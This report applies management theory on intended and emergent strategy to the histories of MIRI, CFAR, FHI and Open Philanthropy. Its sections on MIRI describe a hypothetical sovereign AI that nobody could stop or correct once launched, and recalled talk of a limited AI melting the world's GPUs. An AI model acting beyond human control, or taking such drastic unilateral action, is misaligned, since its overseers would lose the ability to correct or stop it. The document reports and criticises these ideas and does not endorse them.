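# Intended and realized strategies of the early AI safety organizations

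## What is the difference between an intended, a realized and an emergent strategy?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, together with the effort to get companies and governments to act on its findings. The first organizations in the field worried more about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about the software of their day. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People might improve such a system, or it might improve itself, until it far surpassed any human, a level of ability usually called superintelligence. The main technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend or ought to intend. A very capable system that pursued something else could do enormous damage, up to human extinction.

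From 2000 onward, a handful of small nonprofits, university groups and funders published plans for dealing with this danger. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky only came to see alignment as a problem over the next few years.

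The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom started in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from AI. FHI said in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and that the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques of reasoning and decision-making. According to CFAR, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. Its main product was a four-and-a-half-day workshop, which it ran about 60 times before stopping in early 2020. It resumed the workshops in a changed form in 2025.

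Open Philanthropy is the grantmaker among the four organizations, and by far the richest. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare as well as AI.

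All four organizations said publicly what they meant to do, and each ended up doing something at least partly different. Management research has terms for this difference.

### A pattern in a stream of decisions

Writers on management long used "strategy" to mean a plan that leaders make and their organization carries out. Henry Mintzberg thought researchers should investigate whether strategies begin as plans, rather than settle the question by definition. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), he instead defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". By this definition, a shipping firm that buys only second-hand vessels for ten years has a strategy of buying second-hand, whether or not anyone at the firm planned it.

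Mintzberg and McHugh give a practical reason for the change in *Strategy Formation in an Adhocracy* (1985). A researcher who defines strategy by intention alone can study only what people believed they were doing, whereas a pattern in behavior leaves traces that the researcher can date and count. They also widened "decisions" to "decisions or actions", because a decision is already a kind of intention and the researchers had been studying what organizations did.

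An organization's intended strategy is what it said, before acting, that it would do. Its realized strategy is the pattern in what it did. An intended strategy that was realized is called deliberate, and one that wasn't is called unrealized. An emergent strategy is a pattern that formed without an intention or despite one. Mintzberg usually drew this as an arrow from intended to realized strategy, with the unrealized part dropping away along the route and the emergent part joining from the side. An organization can therefore follow a consistent strategy without carrying out its published plan.

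Textbooks use the word "emergent" more loosely. For example, Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies* applies it to the decisions of managers who interpret a plan and adapt it to changing circumstances, which is a much weaker condition than a pattern that nobody intended. The same text credits Mintzberg with suggesting that organizations realize only 10 to 30 percent of their intended strategy. This figure is at most a rule of thumb, since there is no unit for measuring strategy.

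Real cases are nearly always mixed. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated the two kinds as ends of a continuum and asked what it would take to stand at either end. A perfectly deliberate strategy has to meet three conditions:

1. The organization had precise intentions, in enough concrete detail that there was no doubt about what it wanted before it acted.
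2. Virtually everyone in the organization held those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from their leaders.
3. The intentions came true exactly as intended, so that no outside force (a market, a technology, a government) interfered.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires an environment that the organization can predict perfectly, that it controls, or that happens to be entirely harmless to its plans. An organization whose plan depends on what other people will invent, and when, cannot come close to this.

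At the other extreme, a perfectly emergent strategy requires order, meaning consistent action over time, with no intention behind it. Mintzberg and Waters thought this nearly as rare as a perfectly deliberate strategy, because it is hard to imagine people acting consistently for years without any intention. If their actions are not consistent either, there is no strategy.

Between the two ends they placed eight types, which run roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

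| Type | How the pattern arises |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set out precise intentions in a formal plan and use budgets and controls to carry it out in predictable surroundings. |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader in personal control follows a private vision and can revise it at will. |
| Ideological | The members share a vision as a matter of belief, and it changes little. |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad targets, and other people decide what to do inside them. |
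| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedure, and leave the content of the strategy to others. |
| Unconnected | A person or group with loose ties to the rest follows its own pattern, without a common intention or against one. |
| Consensus | Many people adjust to one another until they converge on a pattern that no center laid down. |
| Imposed | Something outside the organization dictates the pattern or removes the alternatives. |

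Umbrella, process and unconnected strategies are easy to misread. Leaders who run an umbrella or a process strategy intend for others to make choices the leaders did not foresee, and Mintzberg and Waters called this deliberately emergent. A funder that picks a field, hires good judges of research and lets its grantees choose their own problems does something similar. An unconnected strategy may be wholly deliberate for the person who pursues it and emergent only for the organization, so the label depends on whose intentions one considers.

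Mintzberg and McHugh's study of the National Film Board of Canada traces the whole process. The Board, a federal agency that dates from 1939, specialized in short documentaries for schools, church groups and similar audiences. Filmmakers proposed films to a committee made up of their elected representatives and people from marketing and production. The head of the Board almost always approved the committee's choices, so the leaders generally did not choose the films themselves. Using the Board's archives, the researchers classified all 2,839 original films it completed between 1939 and 1975 and plotted them by characteristics such as length, language and content. Feature films, those of more than an hour, first appeared in significant numbers in the mid-1960s. *Crafting Strategy*, Mintzberg's 1987 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, explains how this happened. One filmmaker's project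 ran unexpectedly long, the Board turned to cinemas to find it an audience, and other filmmakers saw the opportunity and made long films too. The intended strategy, so far as there was one, was to make short documentaries. Making feature films was an emergent strategy, because the pattern began by accident and spread by imitation. If the Board's leaders had then noticed the pattern and set aside a budget for it, the same strategy would have been deliberate from then on.

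Mintzberg's group usually followed organizations over three or four decades, partly because a strategy can change its status partway through. The studies Mintzberg later collected in *Tracking Strategies* cover six businesses, American policy in Vietnam, an architectural firm, a university and a single professor at that university. So the terms were never meant only for large companies, and nothing obvious prevents applying them to a nonprofit with a dozen employees, although critics have objected that people can find a pattern in almost anything in hindsight.

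### Aim, means and actor

Mintzberg's scheme is too coarse in one respect for the history of the AI safety organizations, because it classes everything an organization intended but did not do as "unrealized", even though these plans met very different fates. It helps to split each stated plan into its aim (the result it was meant to bring about), its means (what someone was to build, write or fund) and its actor (who was to do it), because any one of these can survive when another is dropped.

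Suppose that in 2005 a small charity announces that it will stop floods from killing people in a river valley. That is the aim. The means is a dam, and the actor is the charity itself, with its own engineers. By 2020 the charity has built nothing, so the plan is unrealized. But there are several ways in which this could have come about:

- The county government hired two of the engineers and built the dam from their drawings. The aim and the means survived, and only the actor changed.
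- The charity decided that a dam would cost too much and spent its money on moving houses to higher ground. It gave up the means, but it kept the aim and remained the actor.
- The charity lost interest in floods, and an insurance company bought its rainfall records to set the price of crop insurance. A product of the plan outlived the aim it was supposed to serve.
- The charity closed, and nobody took up its aim, its drawings or its records.

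Only the charity that closed without a successor abandoned its plan outright, meaning that it gave up an intention and no later plan took it over. In the other three histories, a different plan absorbed an aim or a product, meaning that the aim or product continues in that plan, whether the plan is the organization's own or someone else's. "Absorbed" is not one of Mintzberg's terms. A plan can also be partly abandoned and partly absorbed. The charity that moved the houses abandoned its dam, but a new plan absorbed its aim.

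An organization that failed at everything it tried could still claim that its aim had been absorbed, because an aim as broad as "make AI go well" will be part of somebody's plan almost whatever happens. Calling an aim absorbed is therefore informative only if one specifies which part survived and which plan took it in. One also needs evidence of a connection between the two plans. The county might have thought of a dam without any help, so showing that it absorbed the charity's plan requires evidence such as the engineers it hired, the drawings it used, a grant or an acknowledgment in print.

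### What counts as evidence of an intention

Distinguishing these strategies requires knowing what an organization intended before it acted, and people often misreport their past plans. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58 percent disagreed with the original ones. The errors appeared systematic, and Golden thought they might come from faulty memory or from a wish to make past behavior look good.

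Histories of the early AI safety organizations look back ten or twenty years rather than two, and many were written by people with reputations at stake. This report therefore ranks a document written before the outcome above a later recollection of the same intention.

The rule applies even to short and apparently neutral accounts. The history on MIRI's website, which runs to 2025, describes the blog posts that Yudkowsky began to write in 2006 as part of his "field-building efforts". The posts did help to build a field, but whether he wrote them for that purpose has to be established from what he and his colleagues wrote in those years. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) speaks of an "original vision" of helping many donors to give effectively. That may well have been the original vision, but the statement was published to explain a new name that fits it, so it is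 weak evidence of what the founders had in mind in 2014. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, was more candid than most people who write such histories. He called his report an epitaph and warned that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

Recollections are still worth using. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined Golden's study and found the situation "not so dire". They concluded that later accounts are usable when the questions that produce them are reliable and valid, and that researchers should neither reject them nor use them indiscriminately. This is less reassuring for memoirs and blog posts than for questionnaires, because nobody has tested a memoir for reliability. Still, a recollection is often the only source for why a plan changed, because organizations announce new plans much more readily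 than they explain the end of old ones. Mintzberg and McHugh's procedure was a sensible compromise. They first worked out the patterns from dated records in the archives, and only then interviewed veterans of the Film Board about the changes, asking very specific questions drawn from the data to aid memory and limit distortion.

Documents from the time can also be unreliable. Mintzberg and McHugh pointed out that stated intentions can differ from the real ones, and that even a very detailed plan may be a fantasy or a ploy to mislead competitors. A charity has a further motive to misstate its intentions, since its published plan is usually also an appeal for money. A dated plan proves that the organization said it would do something, but not that it meant to. The best evidence of its intentions is usually how it then used its staff time and money.

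A leader's words do not automatically express the organization's intention. Mintzberg and McHugh held that an intention has to be broadly shared before one can attribute it to the organization. In a very small institute whose founder writes most of the public documents, it may be impossible to tell the founder's intention from the institute's. The difference is clear at a grantmaker, because the people who do the work are employed elsewhere and have their own plans.

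The surviving evidence is also uneven, for reasons mostly unrelated to the importance of the decisions. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it had with an expert and wrote openly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, says that this much transparency "didn't scale well" as it grew. Its early intentions are therefore easier to document than its later ones, although most of the money came later.

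## Did the Singularity Institute plan to build the first safe AI itself?

In its early years the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, presented itself as the organization that would build a safe superintelligence. It is less clear how long it kept this intention and how many of its staff ever shared it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued against the plan since 2004, reopened the subject on the online forum LessWrong in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Commenters, some of whom had known MIRI for a decade, disagreed about what it had been planning.

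### From speed to friendliness

The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI soon because, according to MIRI's later history, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, there was no separate safety problem, because an AI smarter than humans would also work out how it ought to treat them, and delay would only postpone the benefits.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption when he looked into how to make such an AI friendly. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, but the change must have been gradual, since Yudkowsky had already written nearly 280 pages on the subject in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). "Friendly AI" was his name for a self-improving AI with humane values. He launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 as background to guidelines in which the institute recommended design features for Friendly AI. Recommendations make most sense if other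 people might build one too, so the institute was probably preparing to advise other developers as well as to build one itself.

Later descriptions of the founding can mislead. *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), a post by MIRI's then executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, says MIRI was founded on the idea that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. That is the language of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that did not yet exist in 2000. The description also omits the founders' original belief that AI would turn out friendly without special effort.

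Yudkowsky's clearest statement about who would build the AI is in a video that was posted online in 2011 and recorded at an unknown date. A commenter on Wei Dai's post transcribed parts of it. Yudkowsky said that his job as a research fellow was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

One participant in the same discussion used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to generate a timeline of the institute's mission statements. The timeline needs checking before it can count as evidence. According to the timeline, the institute's mission in its early tax filings was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 the mission was to develop "the theory and particulars" of such an AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. If these wordings are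 accurate, the institute had moved from creating an AI to developing the theory of one well before it changed its bylaws.

The institute's staff spent little of their time on anything like building an AI. According to MIRI's own history, its main activity from about 2006 to 2012 was community-building. Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists "forming a Friendly AI team" as one of several possible interventions, along with raising awareness and studying ways to confine an AGI. If the institute had already decided to build the AI itself, it probably would not have treated forming a team as an open question.

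### What the institute would have built

Yudkowsky had in mind what people in the field later called a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgment to shape the long-run future. An oracle, by contrast, only answers questions, and a task AGI carries out limited jobs for its operators. The task AGI later replaced the sovereign in MIRI's thinking.

The argument for a sovereign starts from self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm write that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. One proposed solution is to make it want what people want before then. But nobody knows how to write down what people want. Any list of values would contain gaps and mistakes, and an AI beyond human control would make them permanent.

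In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way around this, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The programmers would have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act on the answer, instead of giving it a list of values. "Extrapolated" refers to these hypothetical wishes rather than the ones people express now. Someone who reaches for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned does not, in this sense, want to drink it. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. Yudkowsky also wanted the procedure to keep the programmers' own opinions out of the result, which matters a good deal if a few people are going to build an AI that governs everyone's future.

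A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and an AI of this type chooses the actions with the best expected score. CEV is what Yudkowsky called a meta-utility function, a rule by which the AI derives its utility function from facts about people. At an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he estimated that getting this rule right was about 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI carefully enough that the rule would keep working while the system rewrote itself.

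If this estimate is right and nine-tenths of Friendly AI consists of constructing an AI to an unusual standard, an institute can't finish a safety component and hand it to somebody else's project. Its researchers would already be doing most of the work of building the AI. Muehlhauser added at the same meeting that others could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unsafe AGI, which was a reason not to do all the work in public.

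Yudkowsky also said that people on such a project would check the AI's work during development, using a mature theory to determine how much safety each check added. The project would end when they calculated that further human supervision would do more harm than good and pressed "the big green Run button". By October 2013, though, he considered CEV too difficult to attempt and had put it "off to the side". He said that a team that doubted it could get CEV right on the first try might build a weaker system with people in the loop, but should then use it only to get out of that precarious position.

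### The compromise in the bylaws

In early 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rewrote the mission in MIRI's bylaws. The new text, quoted in MIRI's 2013 post, says the institute exists "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". The institute was to do research, raise awareness, and advise researchers, leaders and the public. It was also to implement, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

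Muehlhauser called this wording a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. He hoped it would never need to, but accepted that trying might prove wisest. He noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of being first. But he worried that the world's elites might ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to develop the mathematics in time.

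This revision kept the plan's aim but had MIRI carry it out itself only if necessary. The bylaws don't specify who would judge that necessity or by what test, so two people with different intentions could both accept them. Mintzberg and Waters count an intention as an organization's only if virtually everyone in it shares or accepts it. By that standard, building the AI was no longer MIRI's intention after early 2013, although it may still have been the founder's.

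Yudkowsky explained why he kept this goal in a LessWrong discussion from the same year, *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* He defined success as "actually constructing an FAI" (a Friendly AI), and thought it would be very dangerous to organize MIRI in any way that did not aim at this. He argued that people who see it as their duty to lecture others are very unlikely to confront the hardest problems. But he also wrote that he would not count his life wasted if someone else reused MIRI's work after the institute had closed. Part of his case for intending to build the AI, then, was that the intention would make researchers confront the hardest problems, and this reason holds even for someone who expects another group to build it.

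In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow, was much less hopeful that MIRI would make the difference. He thought its work was worthwhile but estimated that its existence had lowered the risk of catastrophe by less than ten percentage points. One reason was that AIs could do much of the safety work. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 only slightly superhuman AIs, running 1,200 times faster, should solve it in under a month. If so, whoever could control such AIs would not need a finished theory from MIRI.

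### The meeting of October 2013

The fullest record of what MIRI's two leaders intended comes from a discussion of the institute's strategy on 27 October 2013. According to MIRI (2014), they met three other members of the effective altruism community: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. The visitors also raised technical objections, but Karnofsky opened by asking what MIRI was doing and why.

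Yudkowsky answered that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, he said he did not believe that bringing a set of results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" could make its AI safe, because the builders would need to have been extremely cautious from the start. But he said the project did not necessarily have to be "in MIRI's basement".

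The remark about the basement is the best evidence that Yudkowsky was not insisting on MIRI as the builder. He wanted a project with a far higher level of concern than he could see anywhere in AI at the time, and he knew of no candidate outside MIRI's circle. He said that if the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, turned out to have been running a Friendly AI project that was far ahead of MIRI, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. It would not contradict his views about who could solve it, since he did not hold that only he could.

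Muehlhauser himself asked how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, an objection he called quite reasonable. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't "really process things in those terms", and that he looked at the problem and tried to pull resources toward it. This is a weak answer to a question about feasibility, and it suggests that nobody had worked out how a few researchers would get to a finished AI.

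Karnofsky argued instead that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky's team and had to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have found this more attractive if he could picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky thought that such restraint had precedents, since people had recognized dangerous technologies before and agreed to hold off, often with the government taking control. Muehlhauser was confused that they were arguing about this at all, because he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job.

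The work that the two of them described fits Muehlhauser's account better than it fits "just go do it". MIRI was holding research workshops, and Paul Christiano, a researcher affiliated with it, was turning a result from one of them into a journal article. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Earlier that year, Wei Dai had suspected that all this was preparation, meant to find recruits for a future team and pass the safer problems to academics. Another LessWrong user agreed that this was the intention, but pointed out that the same work would be just as useful if MIRI gave up on the small team and tried to build an academic field. MIRI's work in 2013 therefore doesn't show which of the two plans it was following.

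### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai's 2025 post is about the plan as it stood around 2013. He expected a defender to say that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be, so that it was worth trying in case it proved easy. Wei Dai replied that the plan was a bad one even if alignment was easy, for reasons that people could have seen at the time:

1. MIRI was relying on its own metaethics, meaning its own theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. New and disputed philosophy is a poor foundation for a machine that nobody can correct.
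2. Some safety problems are "illegible", or hard to notice and explain, and a small team could never be confident that it had found them all. If the team was cautious it would never launch its AI, which made the plan pointless. If it launched anyway, the plan was reckless.
3. Success would at some stage have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to violate widely held ethical constraints.
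5. The plan predictably inspired others to join a race to AGI, and made it harder for those who wanted a pause to win attention.

The argument is older than the term "illegible". Wei Dai pointed out in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013) that philosophers had fully solved almost none of their significant problems, whereas the designers of a Friendly AI would be settling several of them, perhaps forever. Shulman had defended the idea of a small team on the ground that it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky's defense was that the philosophers who couldn't agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", so their failures were little evidence about his own prospects. Wei Dai answered that his worry was Yudkowsky getting the philosophy wrong and believing he had got it right, not Yudkowsky failing and wasting his donors' money.

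Karnofsky had the same worry. In the critique of the institute discussed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography. Even after decades of research, cryptographers sometimes prove that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or relied on a faulty definition of security. So MIRI had encountered the argument before it revised its strategy, and Wei Dai is right that the argument did not depend on hindsight.

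Yudkowsky's own history gives the worry some support. He told the October 2013 meeting that he had gone through about ten theories of Friendly AI before arriving at the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he said had turned out to be "crap" as well. He meant that other people did not even get through the first ten. His account shows that he could criticize his own ideas, but also that he could write a book-length account of how to make an AI safe and only afterwards find that it was wrong.

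Christiano doubted a different part of the case, that anyone had to settle deep philosophical questions before building a human-level AI. Designers might instead build machines that pursue what people would want if they had thought for longer, or that leave their owners in control to make further choices. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step. If he was right, the argument from metaethics is much weaker, but the objections about concentrated power and consent are unaffected.

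Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side in the discussion of Wei Dai's post, though he estimated that about a quarter of his argument was devil's advocacy. He had understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was even worse. Listing the plan's faults does not refute that case, which already assumes the plan is very bad. Byrnes expected someone to build superintelligence eventually, because he thought it required ideas more than computing power. He argued that a large international project would have most of the same faults. It too would make up its own metaethics and overlook illegible problems, its key staff could seize enormous power, and it would endanger people who had never agreed to it. If it waited for the whole world's consent, someone else would build superintelligence first.

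As an alternative, Wei Dai had proposed making people more intelligent first, by cloning or embryo selection, and delaying AI until the resulting geniuses had grown up. Byrnes was not persuaded, because today's geniuses mostly do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance unfriendly AI. In his view, more geniuses would probably speed up both, and the world would reach the same outcome sooner.

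Byrnes is right that a plan has to be judged against its alternatives, but Wei Dai's dilemma about launching remains after that comparison. Another participant suggested that MIRI could have tried to solve the problem and, if it failed, built nothing. Wei Dai worried about a team that wrongly believed it had succeeded. He wanted thousands of first-rate researchers to scrutinize a solution over years or decades, which was impossible for a small team that relied on speed and secrecy. MIRI did eventually give up its attempt, much as Shulman had said a small team could. But it gave up because it had not found a solution, so it never faced the harder test of deciding whether to trust one.

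### Did MIRI itself mean to build anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted the premise of Wei Dai's post. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he wrote that throughout that time their plan had been to make technical progress on alignment, create a large public field that could contribute, and improve the judgment of the people who would make the key decisions. He said he understood the years of confidential research much less well. The post had originally described a plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world", but Wei Dai softened the wording after discussing it with Habryka and Jessica Taylor. Habryka saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a superintelligence on what to do with it.

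Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered conversations at the institute about using a limited AI to end the danger, for example by melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, she was told it had to be something much bigger. She concluded that MIRI wanted somebody to take a drastic step, but she was careful not to claim that MIRI meant to take it itself, since the conversations did not show that. She also found a 2013 footnote in which Muehlhauser described how Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI's role. Wei Dai remarked that this had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier and now required hard-to-find evidence.

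Much of this disagreement arises because the participants had different years in mind. Habryka's decade begins around 2015, while Wei Dai was writing about 2013 and earlier. From 2000 to 2003, the institute did plan to build the first safe AI itself, and it existed to create a smarter-than-human AI. The main weakness of the evidence for this is that so much of it comes from Yudkowsky. From 2003 to 2012, the institute still said it intended to build a Friendly AI, as the video shows, but it did little to carry out that plan.

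From early 2013, the most one can attribute to MIRI as an organization is a willingness to build the AI itself if nobody more suitable did. Yudkowsky wanted more than that, and Wei Dai guesses that he was both the person at MIRI most keen on building a world-altering AI and the most powerful person there. For the years after 2013, the discussion contains mainly conflicting recollections. One participant remembered MIRI deliberately switching around 2016 from designing a sovereign AI to designing a limited one that would stabilize the world. That changed what kind of AI should be built but left open whether MIRI would build it.

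## What happened to the outreach, training and strategy research that MIRI handed to others in 2013?

During its community-building years, from about 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute ran a conference, published essays, hosted an online forum and, towards the end, taught classes.

The conference was the Singularity Summit, an annual event with TED-style talks on emerging technology. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people, and its speakers had included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Peter Norvig. The essays, known as the Sequences, were several hundred blog posts on reasoning, bias and AI that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. He published the early ones on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that, according to Sandberg, started at FHI in November 2006. The forum, LessWrong, grew out of that blog and by 2011 had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in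 over 25 places. The classes were two residential courses in 2011, the Rationality Minicamp and the Rationality Boot Camp.

### The plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) sets out three core strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and run the organization better. Much of the detail is about people and money. The institute planned to find corporate sponsors for the Summit and perhaps take it abroad, recruit supporters through LessWrong, and seek more press coverage. It openly said that it cared how well the public reasons because it needed more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

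Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality, which might reach the technical researchers the institute needed, and then return to Friendly AI. So by 2011 the institute saw his writing on rationality as a way to recruit, but this was five years after his first posts and does not show why he began them.

In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute intended to hand off only the training, by encouraging a new organization to take it over so that its own staff could concentrate on Friendly AI research. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, the LessWrong post about the plan, asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the Summit. The most likely reason is that the Summit was starting to make a profit and the institute counted on it as a growing source of funds.

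A year later, the executive director reviewed the plan goal by goal in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He reported that the institute had met all its goals for LessWrong, had found sponsors for the Summit, and had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. But a European Summit had fallen through for lack of funding, the institute had done little to estimate the risk from AI, and the rationality books were on hold. He thought the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much work into launching CFAR.

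Muehlhauser also wrote that donors were anxious to see the institute move from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for this since he became director. He and the donors therefore supported the move away from outreach well before the planning sessions of early 2013 produced the formal decision.

### The division of labor in 2013

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it had once done three things (research, rationality training and the Summit) and now did only research. Compared with the plan of 2011, the changes were these:

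| Activity | Plan of August 2011 | Position in April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality training | Encourage a new organization to do it | CFAR does it |
| Singularity Summit | Keep it, and expand it if profitable | Singularity University owns it, and MIRI helps to produce it |
| Public outreach | Pursue press, websites, videos and books | Much less, since FHI and Cambridge are better placed |
| Strategy research | Estimate the risk and model how it could arise | A minority of the research budget |
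| LessWrong | Keep it active and recruit through it | Not mentioned |

Singularity University, which bought the Summit, was a Silicon Valley school for people interested in fast-moving technologies. The sale reversed MIRI's 2011 plan to keep and expand the Summit. MIRI sold it deliberately, but had formed the intention to do so less than two years earlier.

MIRI said it cut outreach because it was unsure that more would do much good, and because two university groups could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. These were FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a new Cambridge institute for studying threats to humanity's survival, which had attracted wide press coverage in November 2012. Very few people were qualified to do strategy research, meaning research on how AI is likely to develop and what people could usefully do about it now. This was partly why MIRI prioritized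 mathematics instead.

MIRI handed over only the training and the Summit by agreement. FHI and CSER were already doing outreach for their own reasons, so MIRI stepped back from it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either had accepted a task from MIRI, so this part of the division of labor was MIRI's own judgment about who was good at what.

MIRI also wound down this work gradually. In a review of its work in 2013, MIRI counted 16 interviews with experts, 23 analytical blog posts and a dozen papers and book chapters on strategy or exposition. Its staff had also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of a book about superintelligence by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. For 2014, they planned to help promote the book and publish a reading guide to it. MIRI returned to public outreach on a much larger scale a decade later.

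### CFAR and the purpose of rationality training

From the beginning, MIRI wanted to hand off the training so that it could concentrate on research, and it wanted the training to produce more clear thinkers it could recruit. But CFAR described its mission as "cause-neutral", which meant helping people to reason better whatever they cared about.

CFAR changed this in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) compared the change at her organization with Muehlhauser's reform of the Singularity Institute, which she thought had replaced chaos with a simple structure. Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, described the new focus as a partial move towards AI safety, and Salamon objected in the comments. She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk",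 but admitted that she had not worked out how to say this clearly. The two aims were in tension, because people who teach reasoning in order to get help with one problem will be tempted to teach whatever makes that problem look important.

Nine years later, in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon wrote much more directly that she had taken up the work at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to provide a community for people who worked on AI risk and felt cut off from those around them. About 1,900 guests attended a program of four and a half days or longer. Between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. At the workshops, Salamon had paid most attention to guests who might do good safety research, donate or spread the culture. She now regrets this, because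 she thinks it made the community narrower and amounted to doing something "to" the guests.

This recollection appears in an appeal for funds, but it is hardly flattering to the people asking for money, and it agrees with the plan the institute wrote in 2011, before any of it happened. Recruiting for AI safety was therefore a deliberate strategy of both MIRI and CFAR's leader, even during the years when CFAR called itself neutral. It is harder to judge how well the strategy worked. Salamon mentions guests who went on to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, but she does not say how many there were, and some would surely have entered the field anyway.

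CFAR no longer pursues the purpose for which MIRI wanted it. Salamon writes that it does not aim to recruit people to AI safety or persuade anyone about AI policy. Its instructors work very part-time, and about two-thirds of the material comes from the old workshops, which grew out of the Sequences. It held workshops in November 2025 and January 2026. Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* advertises another in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October 2026.

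Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, spoke strongly against bringing it back. CFAR's funding is also uncertain now that it no longer promises donors any benefit for AI safety. On its fundraising page, CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from one fund and $166,000 from a private donor during 2025. Salamon later acknowledged there that the year-end appeal had missed its goal. She says she would rather close CFAR than return to the old model.

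### FHI and the book that outgrew its plan

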